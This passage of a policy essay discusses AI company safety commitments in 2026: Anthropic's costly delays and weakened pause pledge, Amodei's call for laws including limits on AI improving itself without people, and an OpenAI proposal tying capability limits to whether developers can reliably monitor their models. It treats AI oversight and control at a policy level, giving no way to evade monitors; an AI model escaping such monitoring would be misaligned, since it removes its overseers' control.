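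Sacrifices that nobody requested are evidence of staff conviction. Yet nine months earlier Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause on its own. Its written policy had weakened while its conduct became more cautious, so a framework's text can overstate or understate a company's caution. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic had incidents of its own to answer for. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it loses by doing so, but adds that at other times events force its hand in ways that are not obvious from outside.

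Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delays, still rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation on five points: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. He also writes that when recruits tell a rival they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, the rival soon becomes more interested in that practice. If he is right, competition for staff leads companies to copy one another's safety measures without help from politicians, though he is not a neutral source.

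OpenAI made a similar appeal on 30 November 2026, proposing industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). In April 2025, it had instead treated competition as grounds for an exception to its own rules.
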